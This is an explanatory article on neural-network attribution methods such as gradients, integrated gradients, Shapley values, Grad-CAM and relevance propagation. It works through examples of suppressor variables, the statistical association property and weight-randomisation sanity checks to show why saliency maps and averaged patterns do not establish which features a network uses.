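# Why attribution maps and averaged patterns do not establish which features a neural network uses

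## How attribution maps and averaged patterns are made

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class it has learned. It computes these scores through millions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can tell why an image got a given score by reading through them. Attribution methods are calculations meant to explain the score. They give each part of a single input a number intended to measure how much that part matters to the network's output. Arranged in the shape of the input and coloured in, the numbers form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap. A related practice, borrowed partly from neuroscience, is to average many maps, inputs or responses and treat the resulting pattern as a picture of what the network responds to.

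A typical example comes from medical imaging. A network published in 2016 grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan computed a map for one such photograph and laid it over the image, with positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. The researchers marked the lesions that a person could see and confirmed that the map highlighted them. The scores were negative inside the lesions and positive around the rims, so the researchers concluded that the network "focusses on the boundary of the lesion". They expected that retina specialists might use such maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline grades.

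That conclusion takes two steps. The first is to infer from a pixel's high score that the network's output depends on that pixel. The second is to infer from a group of pixels that the network uses a named feature, here the edge of a lesion, although the same pixels also carry colour, contrast, texture and position. Anyone who takes a bright patch on a scan as proof that the network found the disease is taking both steps at once. Whether a map or an average can support these steps depends first on what its numbers represent, which differs considerably between methods.

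### The gradient and its variants

Write f(x) for the network's score for one class, given an input x with parts x₁ to xₙ. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the set of partial derivatives of the score:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the gradient map with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass computes them all. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the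 most", and expected those pixels to lie on the object. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score would change if someone altered a pixel very slightly, starting from this image.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives swing sharply between images that no person could tell apart. They shifted an image by an imperceptible amount along a short line, with the network classifying it correctly all the way, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map M, repeat this n times and take the mean:

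SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed, and a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps. Using more than 50 samples changed little. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, and they acknowledged that the sharpening might have some other cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, shows that the mean of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of f blurred over the noisy neighbourhood of x, rather than the gradient of f itself. Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad therefore measures sensitivity around an image rather than at the image itself.

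Sensitivity is one thing and contribution another. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a linear model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. Now suppose that someone has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second. The first then contributes 1,050 dollars to the total and the second only 100. To get from rates to amounts, one multiplies each derivative by the input:

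(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues proposed this product of gradient and input for networks in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), partly because it made the maps look better. They described it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation is exact for a linear model, but for a network it extrapolates from the slope at the input x to zero. A pixel whose value is already zero gets no score, whatever its derivative.

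### Comparing with a reference input

The gradient can be zero for a feature that clearly affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a function common in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, even though the output is higher than at x = 0.

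Their method, integrated gradients, collects derivatives along the way instead of only at the end. The user picks a reference input x′, which papers usually call the baseline: often a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of words. The method then moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

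A program replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5 per cent. For the flat-topped example, with a reference input of 0, the score is 1, as it should be. Each feature's score is its share of the difference between the output at x and the output at x′, and the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, is convenient, but it is also a source of failure because networks that behave differently can satisfy it with the same scores.

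Shapley values divide up a difference of the same kind by a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for splitting a joint payoff among players. Start with no features present, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The amount depends on which features came before it, so the rule takes the mean over every possible order. If v(T) is the output when only the features in the set T are present, then

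φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of T precede i.

Most networks cannot run with features missing from the input, so the user must choose a definition of v(T). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method, defines it as the expected output given the known features. This is hard to compute, so a common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones with values drawn from the data. Another option is to take the values from a single reference input. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is chosen, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they sum to the output, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's score never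 falls when a change to the model raises or preserves its contribution in every combination. The proof does not determine which v to use. Exact calculation takes on the order of 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, so programs estimate the values from a sample of orderings or by weighted regression.

Occlusion is the most direct of the comparisons, and needs no derivatives. Cover part of the input, run the network again, and record the drop:

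occlusion = f(x) − f(x with the part replaced)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to test whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel affected the classifier's output most. Occlusion measures the effect of covering one region while the rest of the image stays the same, and the result can depend on what covers it, in this case a grey square. It is also slow, because the network has to be run again for every position of the square.

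### Working back through the layers

Two further methods rely on the network's internal structure. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, pass a picture through layers of feature maps, which are grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), usually uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

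1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ.
2. Average those gradients over the Z positions of the grid, which gives each feature map one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i,j).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: map(i,j) = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ(i,j)).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The grid is only 14 by 14 on VGG and AlexNet, two networks popular at the time, which is why people associate the method with soft blobs. The blobs mark regions where the layer is active in patterns that, on average over the image, raise the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues make a stronger claim in a caption, where they describe the heatmap as "where the model has to look to make the particular decision".

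Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands the score back down, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity being handed down relevance. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes it to the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each one supplied:

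Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs supplied 3 and −1, they receive relevance 9 and −3. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above, and the total on every layer stays equal to f(x). A pixel's relevance counts as evidence for the class if it is positive and against it if it is negative. Bach and colleagues define the method by this conservation of relevance, which many different rules can satisfy. A common variant uses a small constant ε to keep the denominator away from zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this variant gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only non-linear function is ReLU.

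*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies a mixture of relevance rules to networks that classify images of tissue. In the resulting maps, pixels are red where they support a class and blue where they contradict it.

### One function, several sets of scores

We can calculate by hand how far the methods differ on the function f(a, b) = 3a + ab. The output is 5 at the input a = 1, b = 2, and 0 at the reference input (0, 0).

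| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | 6 | Rate of change at this input |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 2 | 7 | Estimated loss if the feature went to zero |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 5 | Share of the total change, along a straight line |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 | Share of the total change, averaged over orders |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 7 | Actual loss when the feature goes to zero |

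The function f(a, b) = 3a + ab gives an output of 5 at a = 1 and b = 2. Its derivatives there are 3 + b = 5 with respect to a and a = 1 with respect to b, and multiplying them by the inputs gives attributions of (5, 2). Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along the line from the reference input (0, 0) to (1, 2). At each point (α, 2α) on this line, the derivatives are 3 + 2α and α, which average 4 and ½. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 2 gives (4, 1). Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If a is added first, it contributes 3 and b then contributes 2. If b is added first, it contributes 0 and a then contributes 5. The averages are again (4, 1). Occlusion measures how much the output falls when an input is set to 0. Removing a lowers the output from 5 to 0 and removing b lowers it from 5 to 3, which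 gives (5, 2).

Every row is correct, but the methods treat the term ab differently. This term is worth 2 here and needs both features. Occlusion assigns the whole 2 to each feature, since removing either one eliminates the term, so its scores add up to 7 for an output of 5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the 2 evenly. SmoothGrad would agree with the plain gradient on average, because the derivatives of this function are linear and the noise cancels. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation have no row because they need layers, and the formula has none.

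Some of the agreement in the table is luck. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a reference input of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the entire output to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature one half, and they concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Changing the reference input matters just as much. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients give (½, ½) from a reference input of (0, 0) but (0, 1) from (1, 0), because only the second feature then differs from its reference value.

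Such differences persist in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey themselves hold that disagreement between methods with different settings "reflects the choices, not the model". The arithmetic above supports this, at least for functions this simple.

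### Three kinds of averaged pattern

An attribution map concerns one class score for one input, but people usually want to know what a network does in general. The obvious approach is to average. Simonyan and colleagues were already averaging maps within single pictures in 2013. Their network made its predictions on ten cropped and reflected versions of each picture, and they computed a map for each version and took the mean. Patterns called averages differ in what the mean includes.

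A mean attribution map is the average of the maps for many inputs, (1/N) Σ M(xₙ), such as all the scans that a network has labelled as diseased. It is appealing because it summarises thousands of maps in one picture. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, distinguish attribution for a given sample from feature importance across a whole dataset. A mean map is an attempt to derive feature importance across the dataset from the attributions for individual samples. SmoothGrad also produces a mean map, but it averages the maps for noisy copies of one image.

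Computing the mean input for a class requires only labelled data, not a network or an attribution method. For example, the mean frog image is the sum of all the training images of frogs divided by the number of images. People make these pictures to see what the members of a class have in common, and the pictures can be informative. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) used the mean image of each of the ten handwritten digits as a template and assigned each new digit to the template it matched best. This method was right 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

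In the remaining kind, the network's response decides which inputs enter the mean. Show the network a long series of inputs xₙ, record a response yₙ to each, and compute

Σ yₙxₙ / Σ yₙ

If yₙ is 1 when the network picks a certain class and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the mean of the inputs that the network put into that class. Neuroscientists call it the spike-triggered average when yₙ counts the spikes a nerve cell fires after a stimulus, and they use it to estimate which stimulus drives the cell. Psychologists use a similar average, the classification image, to study how people detect a signal in noise. The reasoning is that some noise patterns resemble the signal and make the observer more likely to report it, so averaging over many trials reveals the template behind the observer's decisions. The technique works on any system whose responses can be recorded, including a network whose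 weights are unavailable. It gives an unbiased estimate of a cell's receptive field only if the stimuli have no preferred direction, which is why experimenters favour white noise.

Borji and Lin fed a million images of pure noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, then averaged the images by the digit the network assigned to them. The network classified most of the noise as an 8. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were mostly easy to recognise, and when used as templates to classify real digits, they were 25.8 per cent accurate. Borji and Lin took this as a hint that such networks extract features in the way human vision does. Their comparison with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, complicates that interpretation, because the averages from logistic regression did not look like digits but were 47.6 per cent accurate as templates.

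## What it means for a network to use a feature

To say that a network uses the edge of a lesion, or any other feature, can be to make one of at least five claims:

- Sensitivity: the output would change if someone altered the feature very slightly, starting from this input.
- Contribution: the output differs from its value at a chosen reference input, and the feature accounts for part of the difference.
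- Dependence over realistic changes: the output changes when the feature alone changes, by amounts and into combinations that occur in real data.
- Association: in the data, the feature has a statistical relation to the target, such as the presence of a disease.
- Reliance on a property: of everything that a region of the image contains, the network responds to one thing in particular, such as shape, brightness or position.

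Association is the odd one out, because it is a fact about the data. A statistician can establish it without any network.

Simple functions show that one of these claims can be true without another. The flat-topped function at x = 2 shows contribution without sensitivity, and an investment with a high return but no money in it yet shows the reverse. Contribution can also occur without realistic dependence. Suppose every scan from a hospital has the same white frame, and a network adds the frame's brightness to its score. The frame contributes to every score when contribution is measured from a black image. But every real scan has the same frame, so it never makes two scans' scores differ.

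Sensitivity can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that a network receives readings x₁ and x₂ from two thermometers that always agree, and has learned f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂). On every real input, the bracket is zero and the output is x₁. But the gradient is (101, −100), so a map would show both readings as very important. We also can't measure dependence on x₂ alone over any realistic change, since x₂ never changes alone. Computing Shapley values by filling in missing features independently raises the same problem, because it evaluates the network on readings that disagree. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the evaluation points for two correlated features, many of them well away from the data, and notes that some combinations may be physically impossible. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to the practice in risk management because it can give implausibly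 large scores to highly correlated features.

### A feature that helps without carrying any information about the class

Confusing dependence with association causes the most trouble in practice, and suppressor variables are the clearest example. A suppressor variable is a feature unrelated to the target that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up the brain signal of interest and a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The best classifier therefore gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, and anyone who takes a large weight as a sign of brain activity will wrongly conclude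 that the second channel contains some.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work with a version in which the cancellation is imperfect. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

X₁ = z + noise₁

X₂ = noise₂

Both noises are normally distributed around zero, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. On its own, X₂ predicts the class no better than a coin toss. It does, however, predict the noise in X₁. The best estimate of that noise is X₂ multiplied by 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), which is about 1.01, and the best possible classifier subtracts the estimate:

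f = X₁ − 1.01X₂

The classifier chooses class +1 when f is positive. The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from about 87 per cent to about 97 per cent. For example, if the noise in X₁ is 1.3 in a case from class −1, then X₁ = 0.3, and a classifier with only X₁ would wrongly choose +1. If X₂ is 1.2 in the same case, f is −0.91, and the classifier that uses both inputs correctly chooses −1.

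The gradient of f is (1, −1.01) at every input, so a gradient map that shows absolute values makes X₂ slightly brighter than X₁. For the case just described, gradient times input gives 0.3 to X₁ and −1.21 to X₂, and integrated gradients from a reference input of zero give the same scores. By contrast, X₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while X₂ averages zero in both, so a picture of the difference between the class averages would be blank at X₂.

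Keeping only the highest scores does not help. In another example from the 2013 paper, the classes differ only in the first channel, but the way the noise is correlated makes the optimal weight on the second channel twice as large as the weight on the first. The first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04, while the weighted combination's is 0.92.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, explain why weights behave like this. They treat the input to a linear model as the sum of a signal, which varies with the target, and a distractor, which does not. The model must give the right output whatever the distractor's value, so its weights must cancel the distractor exactly. If the distractor enters both features, X₁ and X₂, at full strength and the signal enters only X₁, the weights are (1, −1). If the distractor enters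 X₂ at half strength instead, the weights become (1, −2), although the signal has not changed. If the distractor is at full strength in both features but the signal also enters X₂, at half its strength in X₁, the weights become (2, −2), which is the same direction as (1, −1). The distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, so a person who sees only the weights cannot work out where the signal is.

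Several well-known methods have the same problem. Kindermans and colleagues show that on a linear model, the gradient and two of its variants, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, return the weights themselves. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation returns each weight multiplied by its input. With weights (1, −1), a signal of 1 and a distractor of 3, the input is (4, 3) and the relevance scores are 4 and −3, which add up to the correct output of 1. The distractor contributes 3 to the first score and −3 to the second. These contributions cancel in the sum, but they remain on the map.

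There is some evidence that distractors also matter in deep networks. Kindermans and colleagues compared the weights of every neuron in the image network VGG16 with a direction learned from the data. The learned direction captured more of the information about the neuron's output, which they took as a sign that the network devotes much of its computation to cancelling distractors. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes a related effect in concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that researchers use to represent a concept. In simulated activations, the distractor tilted vectors taken from a classifier's weights away from the concept's true direction, but it did not tilt a vector based on the pattern in the data. Neither result shows how often suppressors distort the maps that people rely on. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing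 XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, concede that the extent is hard to estimate and may differ a good deal between applications.

### Weights and class averages are answers to different questions

Class averages can show a feature that the network does not use, even though they are correctly blank at X₂. Suppose we add a third feature, X₃, that is an exact copy of X₁, and the network gives it a weight of zero. X₃ has the same class averages as X₁, so it appears in the averaged pattern as strongly as X₁ does, even though replacing it with random numbers would not change any output.

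| Measurement | X₁ | X₂, the suppressor | X₃, the ignored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of f | 1 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Accuracy after shuffling this feature between cases | 50% | 81% | 97% |
| Difference between class averages | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Covariance with the output | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |

The gradient and the shuffling test show what the function does with its inputs, while class averages show where in the input the classes differ. Class averages are useful to a surgeon who wants to know which tissue takes part in a mental function, and Haufe and colleagues warned in 2013 that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut in the wrong place. But class averages don't help an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network could do without.

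The last row of the table shows the remedy that the same paper proposed for linear models, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. The result, which the paper calls an activation pattern, is proportional to each feature's covariance with the model's output. For X₂ this is 0.506 − 1.01 × 0.5, which is zero up to rounding. When there are two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature's covariance with the label is half the difference between its class averages, so activation patterns and class averages are closely related. Haufe and colleagues tested the remedy on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they had placed the signal themselves. The weights from ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and the best of the penalised versions reached 0.76. The activation patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99, but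 so did the covariance between each channel and the class label, which involves no classifier.

An activation pattern that a simple covariance can match contains little information about how this particular classifier works. It also gives a full score to the copy that the classifier ignores, as the table shows. Haufe and colleagues accept that their maps will highlight channels whose activity merely accompanies the process under study. They do not count this as an error, because such channels are statistically related to that process. This position is reasonable for questions about the brain but not for questions about the classifier, since two classifiers with very different weights can have the same pattern. These problems arise even with averages over the true classes, and averaging over inputs that the network itself has selected adds more.

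Shapley values can measure either how features affect a function's output or what they reveal about it, depending on how the user treats missing features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. If a set of known features is scored by the expected output given their values, then learning that x₂ = 1 raises the score from ½ to 1, because it reveals x₁. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives each feature ¼, although the function doesn't use x₂. If the missing features are instead drawn independently of the known ones, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues conclude that only this second procedure measures how the inputs affect the output. The same problem arises in a similar example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional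 Shapley Values* (2023), where the second feature matches the first only with some probability.

However, people sometimes want a score to credit a feature that the model ignores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the practice of refusing loans to certain neighbourhoods to exclude the racial groups who live there. A lending model may put no weight on race and a large weight on postcode. A score that gives race some of the credit misdescribes the model's formula, but it can alert an auditor that postcode is a proxy for race. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both versions of Shapley values are legitimate, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to describe a particular model or the correlations in the data. That seems right, provided that users say which version they have chosen,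 since a bar chart of the values doesn't show it.

### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people who read attribution maps nearly always assume that the highlighted features are associated with the target. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of tissue, for example, assumes that the patch has something to do with cancer. The paper therefore proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if a non-zero score for a feature (significantly non-zero, where the scores are estimates) always indicates that the feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target.

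Most of the popular methods lack it. The paper's list of these methods draws on derivations by Kindermans and colleagues and by Wilming and colleagues. It includes the gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest input change that would alter the decision. It also includes permutation importance, which is the shuffling test in the table above, and pixel flipping, a removal test that many researchers use to judge the other methods. Both versions of SHAP are on the list. SHAP still lacks the property when it conditions on the known features, because X₂ changes the expected output once X₁ is known, and the Shapley rule gives X₂ half of that change.

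Wilming and colleagues found that a few methods gave X₂ a score of exactly zero in the two-feature problem: activation patterns, two methods based on the average output at each value of a feature, and a version of Shapley values that divides up the model's fit to the target. They attribute this result to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the conditional version of SHAP also uses those correlations but gives X₂ a nonzero score.

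The same weakness appears in images. Wilming and colleagues generated 8 by 8 pixel images with a signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right, so nothing in the upper right corner was related to the class. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and computed maps by more than a dozen methods. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, the maps from LIME, SHAP, relevance propagation and permutation importance all gave substantial scores to the upper right. Relevance propagation and permutation importance scored it above the lower left corner, where the signal was free of the distractor. For methods that explain one image at a time, these maps were means over all the test images. Averaging did not remove the error because the classifier subtracts the distractor in every image.

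The property is a weak test of whether a map reveals what a network uses, and in another respect it is too strict. It is weak because a method can satisfy it without using any information about the network. The difference between class averages satisfies it, and so would a method that scored every feature zero. Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient, and the 8-by-8 study acknowledges that a model may ignore some of the associated features.

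The statistical association property is too strict when features carry information only in combination. Suppose an image belongs to class 1 if two pixels differ and to class 0 if they match, and each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. Neither pixel alone is associated with the class, and both class averages are a uniform grey, but the two pixels together determine the class. A method with the statistical association property would have to leave both pixels blank, and so would miss everything the network depends on. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues more generally that interactions can create information that no single variable contains, and concludes that scoring features one at a time is insufficient. Wilming and colleagues recognise this difficulty for photographs, where objects of every class may appear in the same places and the information lies in the relations between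 pixels. They leave a better definition for such cases to future work.

### Does a network use a suppressor?

One could object that an attribution map correctly highlights the suppressor X₂, because the network uses it in the ordinary sense of the word. Changing X₂ changes the output, and shuffling it lowers accuracy from 97 to 81 per cent.

Haufe and colleagues reply with an even simpler example. Let Y be the target, let X₂ be noise that is independent of Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which returns Y exactly. It gives both inputs equal weight, but its output is statistically independent of X₂ because X₂ cancels in the sum. Examples like this lead them to question the notion of a model "using a feature" or basing its decision on one. They add that intervening on X₂ would not change the output.

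Whether that last statement is true depends on what an intervention changes. If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2 and the output is 1. If something in the world raises X₂ to 5, X₁ falls to −4 and the output is still 1. If someone changes X₂ to 5 in the data file without changing X₁, the output becomes 3. Janzing and colleagues likewise distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers that a program receives. Only the numbers cause the output, so for a question about the program they recommend changing some of the numbers and leaving the others alone.

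Defenders of the association requirement also argue that X₁ and X₂ are correlated, so nobody can manipulate them independently without leaving the distribution of the training data. This argument is convincing for the two thermometers but less so for suppressors. In the example with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, X₁ = 0.3 can occur with either X₂ = 1.2 or X₂ = −0.6, and neither combination is unusual. The classifier outputs −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so its output does depend on X₂ over realistic changes. Without X₁, however, X₂ gives the classifier no information about the class.

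The objection therefore succeeds as far as dependence goes, and Haufe and colleagues come close to granting it. They say that most attribution methods aim to find the features that a model actually uses, and that a developer may want such a list in order to remove unused inputs. Their complaint is that the list does not include the role that each feature plays. Two of their examples show how much this matters:

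- A disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the part that is due to age. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may know that it is not and reject a sound model.
- A hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. It may be exploiting a relation between sex and job performance in the data. It may equally be removing the effect of sex from some other measurement, so that its output no longer varies with sex.

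In the hiring case, an auditor who looks only at the size of the score cannot tell whether the model is discriminating or correcting for discrimination. Knowing the weights is not enough either, because the same weights would mean something different if the features were independent. The auditor also needs to know how the features are related in the data, and preferably what causes what. Anyone who hopes to act on an explanation needs to know this too, because changing a suppressor will change the model's prediction but not the disease or job performance being predicted.

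As a practical compromise, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are associated with the target and also score highly under a conventional method. In the three-feature example, this keeps only X₁, which is correct if the question is which inputs the model uses as evidence in their own right. In the matching example, it would still discard both pixels.

### Which property of a region the network responds to

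So far each feature has been a single number. In images, people usually want to name something larger, such as a shape, but a map of pixel scores doesn't show which property of the pixels the network responds to. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses this problem for watermarks, a standard example of a network relying on a shortcut. If many photographs of one class carry a watermark, a network can recognise the watermark and ignore the object. But a highlighted watermark may have no relation to the class. The network may be subtracting it to recover what lies underneath, which is sensible and makes the watermark a suppressor. Both cases involve the same region, and the maps may also be the same.

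A region can also mislead when it contains no suppressors. Suppose that healthy scans are entirely black and diseased scans contain a small cross made of five white pixels of value 1. A network adds up all the pixel values and reports disease if the total is above 3, so it relies only on total brightness, regardless of the pixels' shape or position. For a diseased scan, gradient times input gives each of the five pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel a score of zero, so the map shows exactly the cross. Each pixel of the cross is associated with the disease and contributes to the network's score, and blackening it lowers that score. A person looking at the map would naturally say that the network recognises crosses, but five white pixels scattered anywhere on the scan would get the same score of 5, and a cross half as bright would score 2.5 and be reported as healthy.

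The map of the diabetic eye has the same ambiguity. A network that responds to local contrast, or to the colour of the surrounding tissue, could plausibly produce the same scores as one that detects outlines. Distinguishing these possibilities would require images where one property changes and the others stay fixed, such as lesions with the same outline but a different colour.

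## Maps that barely change when the network's weights are randomised

A network's weights hold everything it has learned from its training data, so replacing them with random numbers erases that learning and makes the class scores meaningless. If a researcher then computes a new attribution map for the same image and it looks like the old one, neither map can be a record of what the network learned, because the randomised network has learned nothing. Randomising the weights therefore tests whether a map depends on training at all. This is a more basic question than the one left open by the map of the diabetic eye, which was whether the network responds to a lesion's outline or its colour.

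Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this reasoning into two tests. In one example, they took a network trained to estimate a patient's age from bone X-rays and used Guided BackProp to compute a map for a child's X-ray. Guided BackProp is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output. When they gave the network completely random weights and computed the map again, it was virtually indistinguishable from the first.

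### The tests of 2018

The weight test works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

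Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. They ran these layer-by-layer tests on several small networks that recognised handwritten digits or clothing, and on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages.

They compared maps by four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and the fourth was a correlation between the directions of edges. When they compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

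Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided BackProp maps did not change, nor did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of a Grad-CAM map and a Guided BackProp map. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost at once for signed values.

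The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 3, −1). With randomised weights, the gradient might be (−1, 4, −2, 2), which gives (0, 0, −2, 2). The signs have reversed, but both maps are blank where the image is black, so a white digit on a black background will show up whatever the weights are.

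The label test checks whether a map depends on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected. Guided BackProp maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit in the image. Integrated gradients and gradient times input maps also kept the shape of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

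The maps from the methods that failed the randomisation test closely resemble the output of edge detectors, standard image-processing tools that mark sharp transitions in a picture without using a network. The design of convolutional networks partly explains this. Consider a single layer that applies one random 3 × 3 filter everywhere, followed by ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. Across a uniform patch they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the states change, so the gradient does too, and the edge appears on the map.

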